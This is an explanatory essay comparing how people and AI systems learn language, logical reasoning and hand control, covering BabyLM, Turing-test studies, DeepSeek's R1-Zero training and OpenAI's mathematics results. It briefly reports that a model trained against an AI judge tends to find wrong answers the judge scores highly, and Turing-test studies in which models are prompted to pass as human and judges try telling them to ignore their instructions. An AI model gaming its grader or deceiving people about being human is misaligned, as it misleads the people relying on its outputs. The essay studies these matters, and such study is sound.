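Pretraining differs from trial and error because the text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted, and the prediction has no effect on the text. A learner who guessed "milk" and received no reward would know that "milk" was wrong but not whether to say "tea" or "sand" next time. Learning which of 50,000 equally likely words came next conveys more than 15 bits of information, while each of Turing's yes-or-no signals conveys at most one. If the probability of the correct word counted as a "reward", any way of fitting a formula to data would count as trial and error.

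After pretraining, companies usually train the model on examples of good answers, then have it write its own, which people or other programs rate. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion connections, trained this way, to those of a pretrained model more than 100 times its size. The larger model already wrote fluent English, so the ratings mainly taught the smaller one what people want from an answer. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

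### A child's year and a model's library

In the 1980s Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families. They later estimated that children heard about 3 million words a year in the poorest homes and 11 million in the homes of professionals. Later studies, in which children wore recorders all day, found an average of about 12,000 adult words a day, or a little over 4 million a year.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the models in the conversation tests below, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words. At 5 million words a year, a child would need over 2 million years to hear that many. The comparison is unfair to the model in one way, because a child who hears "dog" can often see the dog, follow the speaker's gaze and ask questions. Even so, large models almost certainly learn language less efficiently than children do.

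A research competition called BabyLM tests how well models learn from a more realistic amount of language. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two standard tracks, which allow fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. At 5 million words a year, that is two years or twenty years of listening. One of the tests uses pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best entries in 2023 and 2024, trained on 100 million words, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, about as often as Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens.

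These results weaken but don't refute the claim that nobody could learn grammar without inborn rules from the amount of language a child hears. Only 39 per cent of the text in the first competition was of a kind children plausibly hear, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included Wikipedia. The winning systems also went through the same text many times. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that, with so little text, the result depends mostly on the design of the network. The designer's choices may then play the role that Chomsky gave to inborn structure.

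BabyLM researchers have also tried adding reward. For *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a team trained a small model only on conversations, then used several methods to make it more communicative. The model did worse than standard models on most of the usual tests, and reinforcement learning had mixed or harmful effects. Learning from pairs of better and worse replies made it better at picking sensible continuations of a dialogue. The 2026 BabyLM competition has a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

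### Languages that no child would learn

Chomsky has an argument that doesn't depend on quantity. He argues that if children have an inborn design for language, there should be languages they cannot learn normally. He says language models learn these "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing about human language from them.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested Chomsky's claim by altering the English text from BabyLM and training small GPT-2 models on each version. Some versions had shuffled words, and another placed verb endings four words late, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". No known language places endings by counting words. The models learned the altered languages less efficiently than English and reached higher perplexities, which contradicts the claim, at least for these models.

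The dispute then moved to what the comparison proves. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hardest language was a random shuffle, which any learner would find difficult because it has less order to learn. The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out that putting the ending directly on the verb can also be described as a counting rule with a count of zero. A fair test would compare a counting rule with a rule about phrases.

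Tests in more languages have given less clear results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than scrambled versions of it, but did not learn all the real languages better than all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, and its models often did better on the impossible version. These results suggest that the models learn some kinds of order more easily than others, but that this difference doesn't match the boundary linguists draw.

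That line is partly theoretical, since nobody has raised a child on a language with counting rules. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules such as always putting the word for "not" in a fixed position. People learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe important for language, increased only as they learned the real rules. So adults can learn "impossible" rules, though perhaps as puzzles rather than as language.

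### Conversation tests with a person and a machine

Turing's game tests how well a machine converses, regardless of how it learned language. For decades programs did badly at it. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, used a simpler version in which a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. GPT-4 was judged to be human in 49.7 per cent of games, the 1960s program Eliza in 22 per cent, and real people in only 66 per cent.

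Jones and Bergen then ran Turing's version of the test, with two witnesses. They first reported the results in 2025 and published them, with a longer test added, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge exchanged typed messages on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They took turns as judge and witness over 1,023 games, and the typical game had only eight messages.

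Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge they were human. Others also received a *persona*, an instruction to reply as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The figures below show how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
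| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50 per cent would mean that judges couldn't tell the two apart. With its persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. Without it, the difference between GPT-4.5 and Eliza was not statistically significant. The persona evidently gave GPT-4.5 a character to play but no new knowledge of English. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. In the 2026 paper, he and Jones reply to critics of prompting that any program needs some instructions. Still, people had done part of the work by trial and error. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024)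 reports that the researchers developed an earlier version of such a prompt by reading transcripts of failed and successful games and revising it.

Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. GPT-5, used in place of GPT-4.5, was judged to be the human in 59 per cent of its games, Llama in 56 per cent and Eliza in 17 per cent.

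Judges mostly made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent of games, although Turing had expected questions about chess and arithmetic. The judges who said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often. Some took Eliza for the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human being, rather than its intelligence, and that this idea can change as people get used to machines.

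### Newer and harder versions

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text and whose everyday spoken form differs greatly from its formal one. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona from the instructions given to human players, adding only that its answers should match the length of the human's. Judges could ask anything and had no time limit. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

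This weakens Bergen's suggestion that a model needs people to tell it how to seem human, though matching the length of the answers removed a useful clue. The sample is also small. If the undecided judges are left out, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 67 per cent. Judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person.

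Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked whether judges fail to tell machine text from human text because the clues are absent or because they miss them. Over 3,800 people read pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, to questions about stories involving deception or irony. On a scale where 0 means guessing, judges scored 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5 when asked to find the machine's answer, and 1.10 and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. But a simple statistical formula using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge. The machine's text therefore differed from human text in ways that most people didn't use. These judges saw only single written answers, whereas a live judge can ask follow-up questions.

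Speech gives machines away more easily. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified about 73 per cent of recorded dialogues.

Imitating a particular person should be harder than imitating people in general. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had 20 of the author's friends and colleagues talk to both the system and the author. They picked the real author 13 times out of 20. Random guessing would produce at least 13 correct picks about one time in eight, so the study is too small to settle whether they could tell the two apart.

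### Does text carry meaning?

A machine might converse well without understanding what is said. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, whereas text contains only the words.

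Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. The other person does not notice during small talk, but then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus, which has never seen a bear or a stick, could not help.

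This has held up poorly as a prediction about machines. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which gave useless replies, but current models answer such questions sensibly. A defender can say that people have written a lot about bears and sticks, so a model can answer without knowing what they are. That may be true, but then good answers can't settle the question, and the argument has to rest on the definition.

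Critics have made two objections to the definition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. We understand "postulate" or "uncle" mainly through such relations, and text contains many of them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a word refers to what it does because of its history in a community of speakers. Someone who has overheard the name "Ulan Bator" once and knows nothing else about it can still ask where Ulan Bator is. On this view, a model that takes its words from human speakers may refer to bears without having encountered one.

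In one experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that its internal activity recorded which squares each player held, and when they altered that record, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. So learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of what generated it. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, while the octopus had to deal with a world that has no fixed board or exact rules.

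Bender and Koller limited their argument to training on text alone. Many current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so the argument doesn't apply to them without changes. Nobody has shown how much of the gap these additions close.

### Language and thought in the brain

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has collected evidence that talking and thinking rely on different parts of the brain, although people tend to assume that someone who talks well can think well. She first locates each person's *language network* by comparing their brain activity when they read sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. The network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly to sentences in any language the person knows, but little or not at all when the person does arithmetic, solves logic problems or reads computer code, which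 engage other regions.

Brain scans show which areas are active but not which are necessary, so patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe damage to their language areas. They couldn't reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", yet they knew that 59 − 13 differs from 13 − 59 and could work out sums with brackets. Other patients who have lost nearly all language can still play chess. In 2024 Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded from such cases that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thinking doesn't require it.

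The conclusion applies better to adults than to children. These patients learned language before their injuries, which may have helped them acquire the abilities they kept. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language are often late to understand what other people believe, which suggests that language matters for developing some kinds of thought.

The separation also isn't evidence of how a language model works. Most of these models use a single network for everything, and predicting the next line of a proof may require something like reasoning. The brain evidence undermines the inference from fluent speech to other abilities. With people that inference is usually safe, because a healthy adult who can chat can also plan a journey and add up a bill. A machine that learned by predicting text may be fluent without having those other abilities, and a judge who spends five minutes on small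 talk has tested only its fluency.

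## Logical thought: reasoning experiments and scored problems

Logicians have already written down the rules of logic, which should make it the easiest of the three abilities to specify, but people often don't reason by those rules.

### Wason's four cards

In the 1960s the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other." Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

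Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule, so the only cards worth turning are those that might have both.

| Card | What could be on the back | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| D | A number other than 3 | Yes |
| F | Any number | No, because the rule doesn't cover F |
| 3 | Any letter | No, because a D would fit the rule and so would an F |
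| 7 | A D | Yes |

The answer is D and 7. In early experiments that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled, 59 of 128 people chose D and 3, and only 5 chose D and 7. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got such puzzles right less than half the time.

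In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave 40 students in Florida the same problem in a different form. The students imagined that they were police officers enforcing the rule "If a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19." The cards showed a beer, a Coke, and the ages 22 and 16. Beer and 16 correspond to D and 7. Those two cards were chosen by 29 students, but none of the 40 solved an abstract version. If people applied the logic of "if" regardless of the subject, the two versions would be equally hard.

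### Belief bias

Content also affects how people judge an argument that someone else has made. Lampinen and colleagues give these examples:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

The two arguments have the same invalid form, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Yet people often accept the argument about essays and are much less likely to accept the one about professors. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In one experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

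### Why content matters

Evans suggested that in Wason's puzzle people simply pick the cards the rule mentions. He tested this by adding a "not" to the rule. If the rule is "If a card has a D on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other", then D and 3 are the right cards to turn. People do much better on this version, though they probably reason no better.

Matching cannot explain the results with the drinking rule, because it would lead people to check the beer and the 22-year-old. Griggs and Cox thought that their students remembered the law and people who had broken it. In support, they found that a rule about postage on sealed envelopes, which had helped British volunteers, did not help students in Florida, where no such rule existed. Their explanation fits the claim that intelligence is trial and error with memory.

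Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn a general pattern for reasoning about permission. They tested this with a rule that had no familiar content, that anyone who wants to take "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". About 61 per cent of people solved this version, compared with 19 per cent for an abstract rule about cards. Leda Cosmides proposed in 1989 that natural selection has equipped people to detect cheats. Her volunteers did well on an unfamiliar rule from an invented tribe, that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. But this is also a rule about permission, so the result fits Cheng and Holyoak's theory as well. It cannot show whether the ability is learned or inborn.

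Some critics object that the two kinds of puzzle differ in more than content. The police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas Wason's participants had to decide whether the rule was true.

In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that choosing D and 3 is sensible if people treat the cards as evidence about the wider world. To find out whether eating tripe makes people ill, you would question people who had eaten tripe and people who were ill. You wouldn't question everyone who felt well, since most of them have never eaten tripe. This explains well why the habit might be useful, but Wason's question concerned only four cards.

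### The same errors in language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of these problems to people and to five language models of the time, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. In the card puzzle everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

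The models did not make exactly the same errors as people. They picked the cards mentioned in the rule less often, and a card like F more often. Similar success rates can therefore come from different processes.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Alternatively, the models may have learned the bias because most text is about believable situations, so relying on belief helps to predict it. Neither explanation involves rewarding the models for reasoning.

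In 2025 Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues found the bias in more recent open models too, and traced it to the way the models represent validity and plausibility internally. The two representations were so alike that artificially strengthening one changed a model's judgement of the other. But these models were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the result does not show that the best models still have the bias.

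### Early success with proofs

Computers could prove theorems in formal logic by the 1950s. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Three years later Hao Wang's program proved more than 200 of the book's theorems within minutes. In 1996 a program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that mathematicians had failed to answer since the 1930s. In each case the permitted steps and the goal were exactly specified, so a program could try enormous numbers of steps and detect when it had reached the goal.

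In standard logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, and will withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Researchers therefore invented logics with default rules, which apply unless other information overrides them.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how such a logic can fail on a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a turkey. The default rule is that things stay as they are unless there is a reason for them to change. We conclude that the gun stayed loaded and the turkey died. But the logic also allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the turkey lived. Each story departs from the default once, through the turkey's death or the gun's unloading, so the logic gave no grounds for choosing the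 first. Logicians repaired this example in several ways, but many of the repairs gave odd results in other cases.

### Reward for answers that a program can check

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out long working before they answer. Their makers train them partly by trial and error, and the Chinese company DeepSeek documented how in January 2025. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, the procedure was as follows:

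1. DeepSeek began with a model that it had already pretrained to predict text.
2. The model received a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
3. It wrote 16 attempts, each with working followed by a final answer.
4. A program rewarded the attempts with the right answer, and gave some credit for following the required format. Nobody marked the working.
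5. Training made the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
6. The process repeated with new questions for thousands of rounds.

Leaving aside the credit for format, each attempt gets a score that depends on how the others did:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and receive 1, while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.433. Each right attempt then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that question.

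This is ordinary reinforcement learning. One attempt is an episode, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action. The written working also acts as a kind of working memory, since the model can refer back to it. On a demanding American school competition, R1-Zero's success rate rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. During training its working grew longer, and it began to go back and check earlier steps, though nobody had shown it examples of this.

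Yes-or-no signals were enough to train R1-Zero, despite Turing's objection that they convey too little, because pretraining had already given the model most of the ability it needed. Trial and error strengthened what the model could already do occasionally. If a model solves a problem 15 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93 per cent. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, 16 tries would almost never earn a reward.

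DeepSeek also had to do more than reward right answers. R1-Zero's working mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company first gave the released model, R1, a few thousand readable examples. It then trained smaller models on R1's worked solutions. One of these scored about 73 per cent on the same competition, while a model of the same size trained by trial and error scored about 47 per cent.

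### Why the answer must be checkable

The procedure needs a marking method that is hard to fool and uses little computation, because it must mark huge numbers of attempts. In the competition DeepSeek used, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can mark them instantly and a blind guess seldom succeeds. But an attempt that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward.

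A proof has no short answer to compare with a known solution. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that research problems that need a complete argument are hard to mark without experts. A company could train another model as a judge, but DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning because the model being trained tends to find wrong answers that the judge scores highly. The remaining option is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, as AlphaProof did, so that a program can check every step.

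### Problems with known answers

The most striking improvement has been on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult maths problems with checkable answers run by the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the tier with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the whole collection. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

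The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections cannot explain the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving only about 9 per cent of the others. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though Epoch withholds some of them.

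Competitions with written proofs are a somewhat different test because people mark them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. It gave no answer to the sixth. Members of the team told Scientific American that not answering was progress, because earlier models tended to invent an answer.

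### OpenAI's manuscripts

Open questions are harder still to mark, because nobody knows the answer in advance. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research, under the name First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew a claim to a sixth solution but thought its model had probably solved at least five. In August the company published solutions to ten long-standing problems, each with a complete Lean proof, according to Quartz (2026).

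On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so 372 families from 4,000 problems is not a success rate.

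OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one of the manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

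Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement someone typed in, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. In September, the same model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof still solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

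In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official statement of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence proved in the released code. This is one critic's reading, but it shows that people can disagree about whether a proof proves the right thing even when a program can verify every step.

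### Research without a finishing line

In open-ended research, unlike in a stated mathematics problem, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments and six days to write a paper. The original authors then marked the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

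The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Yet the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The logs show where the agents failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and finished with more than half their credit for the model unspent. They asked an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

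Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research could provide rewards for training models. But their AI reviewer had seen only bad papers, so they cannot tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. The same difficulty with checkable answers arises here, and it may explain why the engineering, which gives clear signs of success, went so much better than the research.

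The evidence is thin because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that a machine had written the submissions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model and software probably wasn't the whole cause, though stronger models have appeared since.

### What scored problems leave out

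A scored problem has already been framed as a question with an answer. Roitblat argues in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* that tests favour problems with a clear goal and a set number of possible solutions. The hard part of many other problems is finding a useful way to see them. Suppose a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones. How many must you take out to be sure of a matching pair? People tend to start calculating from the ratio, which is irrelevant because, with only two colours, three socks are always enough.

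Roitblat adds that such problems often give no sign of progress until they are nearly solved, and that most machine learning depends on such signs. This objection is weaker now that R1-Zero has learned from rewards that came only after its final answer. But researchers often don't know whether a problem is worth solving or has an answer, while the person who sets a puzzle has already settled both. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model proposed some of the problems it solved, because the problems are so specialised. If so, the model also did part of the work of choosing problems, but Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had.

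Scoring an answer for correctness also doesn't measure whether people can learn from it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

A right answer also does not show how the solver found it. In 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of these problems had missed. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate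 methods for measuring machine cognition. One of her cautionary examples is a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' involuntary movements.

The scores are also a poor measure of ordinary human reasoning. Hardly anyone could solve a FrontierMath problem, and most people fail Wason's puzzle, yet nearly everyone knows that the gun stays loaded and that Tweety the penguin can't fly.

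## Fine motor control: laboratory hands and working robots

Nearly everyone can also pick up a full cup without spilling it. Conversation tests and scored problems leave out this ability, as do some definitions of artificial general intelligence. Researchers have learned about it by measuring people's hands as they perform tasks and by trying to build machines to do the same tasks.

### What a hand does when it lifts a cup

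More than 30 muscles move the hand's 27 joints, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, which cites the BBC. Brooks reports in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, drawing on the work of the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, that the skin of the palm and fingers contains about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some receptors respond to shape and steady pressure, others to stretching of the skin, and the Meissner corpuscles to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

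The physics of holding a cup is simple. Suppose a paper cup of tea weighs 3 newtons, or about 300 grams, and you hold it between your thumb and fingers. Each side then has to support half the load. Friction can support at most the force of the squeeze multiplied by the friction coefficient, a number that depends on the two surfaces. Therefore:

minimum squeeze = (load / 2) / friction coefficient

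The load equals the cup's weight while the cup is still, and is about 20 per cent more while it accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared.

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Squeeze to hold the cup still | Squeeze to start lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry card | 0.5 | 3.0 newtons | 3.6 newtons |
| Damp card | 0.3 | 5.0 newtons | 6.0 newtons |

A squeeze that is right for a dry paper cup will drop a damp one, and a squeeze strong enough for any cup would crush the paper. The formula gives the exact force, but it doesn't explain how a hand finds out the friction coefficient.

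In the 1980s Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift a small object and changed its surface between silk, suede and sandpaper. People gripped it slightly harder than necessary and tightened their grip as the load increased, before the object could slip. They based their initial force on the previous lift. If the surface had changed, they corrected the force about a tenth of a second after touching it. When the object slipped, they tightened their grip about 70 milliseconds later, faster than anyone can react deliberately, and often without noticing the slip.

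This is learning from one's own results with the help of memory, on a very small scale. But a slip carries more information than a reward of zero, because it shows that the hand should squeeze harder and not only that something went wrong. Formal reinforcement learning, which uses only the reward, is therefore a poor model of how people adjust their grip.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, gives a newer example. Language models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they can't write down the answer with a pencil.

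The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to handle objects every day, so natural selection made our brains very good at it, and handling a cup now feels easy. They seldom needed mathematics, which takes noticeable effort because our brains did not evolve to do it.

This explains well why some skills feel easy, but less well which skills are hard to build. Running is older than tool use, and robots now run faster than people. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026). The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. In the same article, Karen Liu of Stanford University explains that a sprinting robot can follow a planned path, with the force at each joint calculated for every millisecond. Understanding AI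 (2026), a newsletter, quotes a robotics executive who says dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A shirt or a bag of crisps, by contrast, changes shape when a robot touches it.

Physical Intelligence also offers another explanation, that there is too little data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm while washing a greasy pan, because everybody already knows how to do it and nobody can put it into words. If lack of data is the main obstacle, robots should improve as companies record more handling of objects, which the evolutionary explanation does not predict.

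### How children practise

In a 2012 study, Karen Adolph and colleagues at New York University filmed babies aged 12 to 19 months as they played freely. In an average hour, the babies took 2,368 steps and fell 17 times. At that rate, a baby who moves around for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times. Babies who had been walking longer took more steps and fell less.

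The counts alone do not prove that practice caused the improvement, since the babies were also growing. In 1940 Wayne and Marsena Dennis reported that Hopi babies who spent much of their first year strapped to cradleboards began walking at about the same age as other Hopi babies. Maturation evidently has a large influence on when babies start to walk.

Adolph's experiments with slopes are better evidence for learning. Babies who had just begun to crawl went headlong down steep slopes, and an experimenter had to catch them. After some weeks of crawling, they refused slopes that were too steep. When the same babies began to walk, they stepped over the edge of slopes they had refused as crawlers, and had to learn again. If age alone had made them careful, they would have stayed careful when they began to walk.

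In 2006 Amy Joh and Adolph had children aged 15 to 39 months walk a path with a clearly marked pit of soft foam. Children in every age group generally needed several falls before they avoided the pit, but more of the older ones learned from a single fall, as adults did. This fits the idea that trial and error becomes more efficient as memory for particular events improves.

Nobody explains to babies how to walk, so walking comes closer to the strong form of the thesis than language or logical thought does. But newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, so they don't start from nothing.

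Skilled use of the hands also takes years of practice. Hans Forssberg, Johansson and others found in 1991 that one-year-olds don't increase grip force and lifting force together, as adults do. They often squeeze first, and may push the object down against the table before lifting it. Children improve quickly until they are about two, then more slowly for several years.

### A hand trained in simulation

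A robot that fell 100 times a day would soon need repairs, so engineers often let it practise in a computer simulation first. The best-known example with a robot hand is from October 2019, when OpenAI showed one solving a Rubik's cube. The hand came from a small British company, Shadow Robot, and the program that controlled it had about 13,000 years of simulated practice, according to Smith in *Handle with care*. That is about 114 million hours, compared with about 2,200 hours a year for a baby who moves around for six hours a day.

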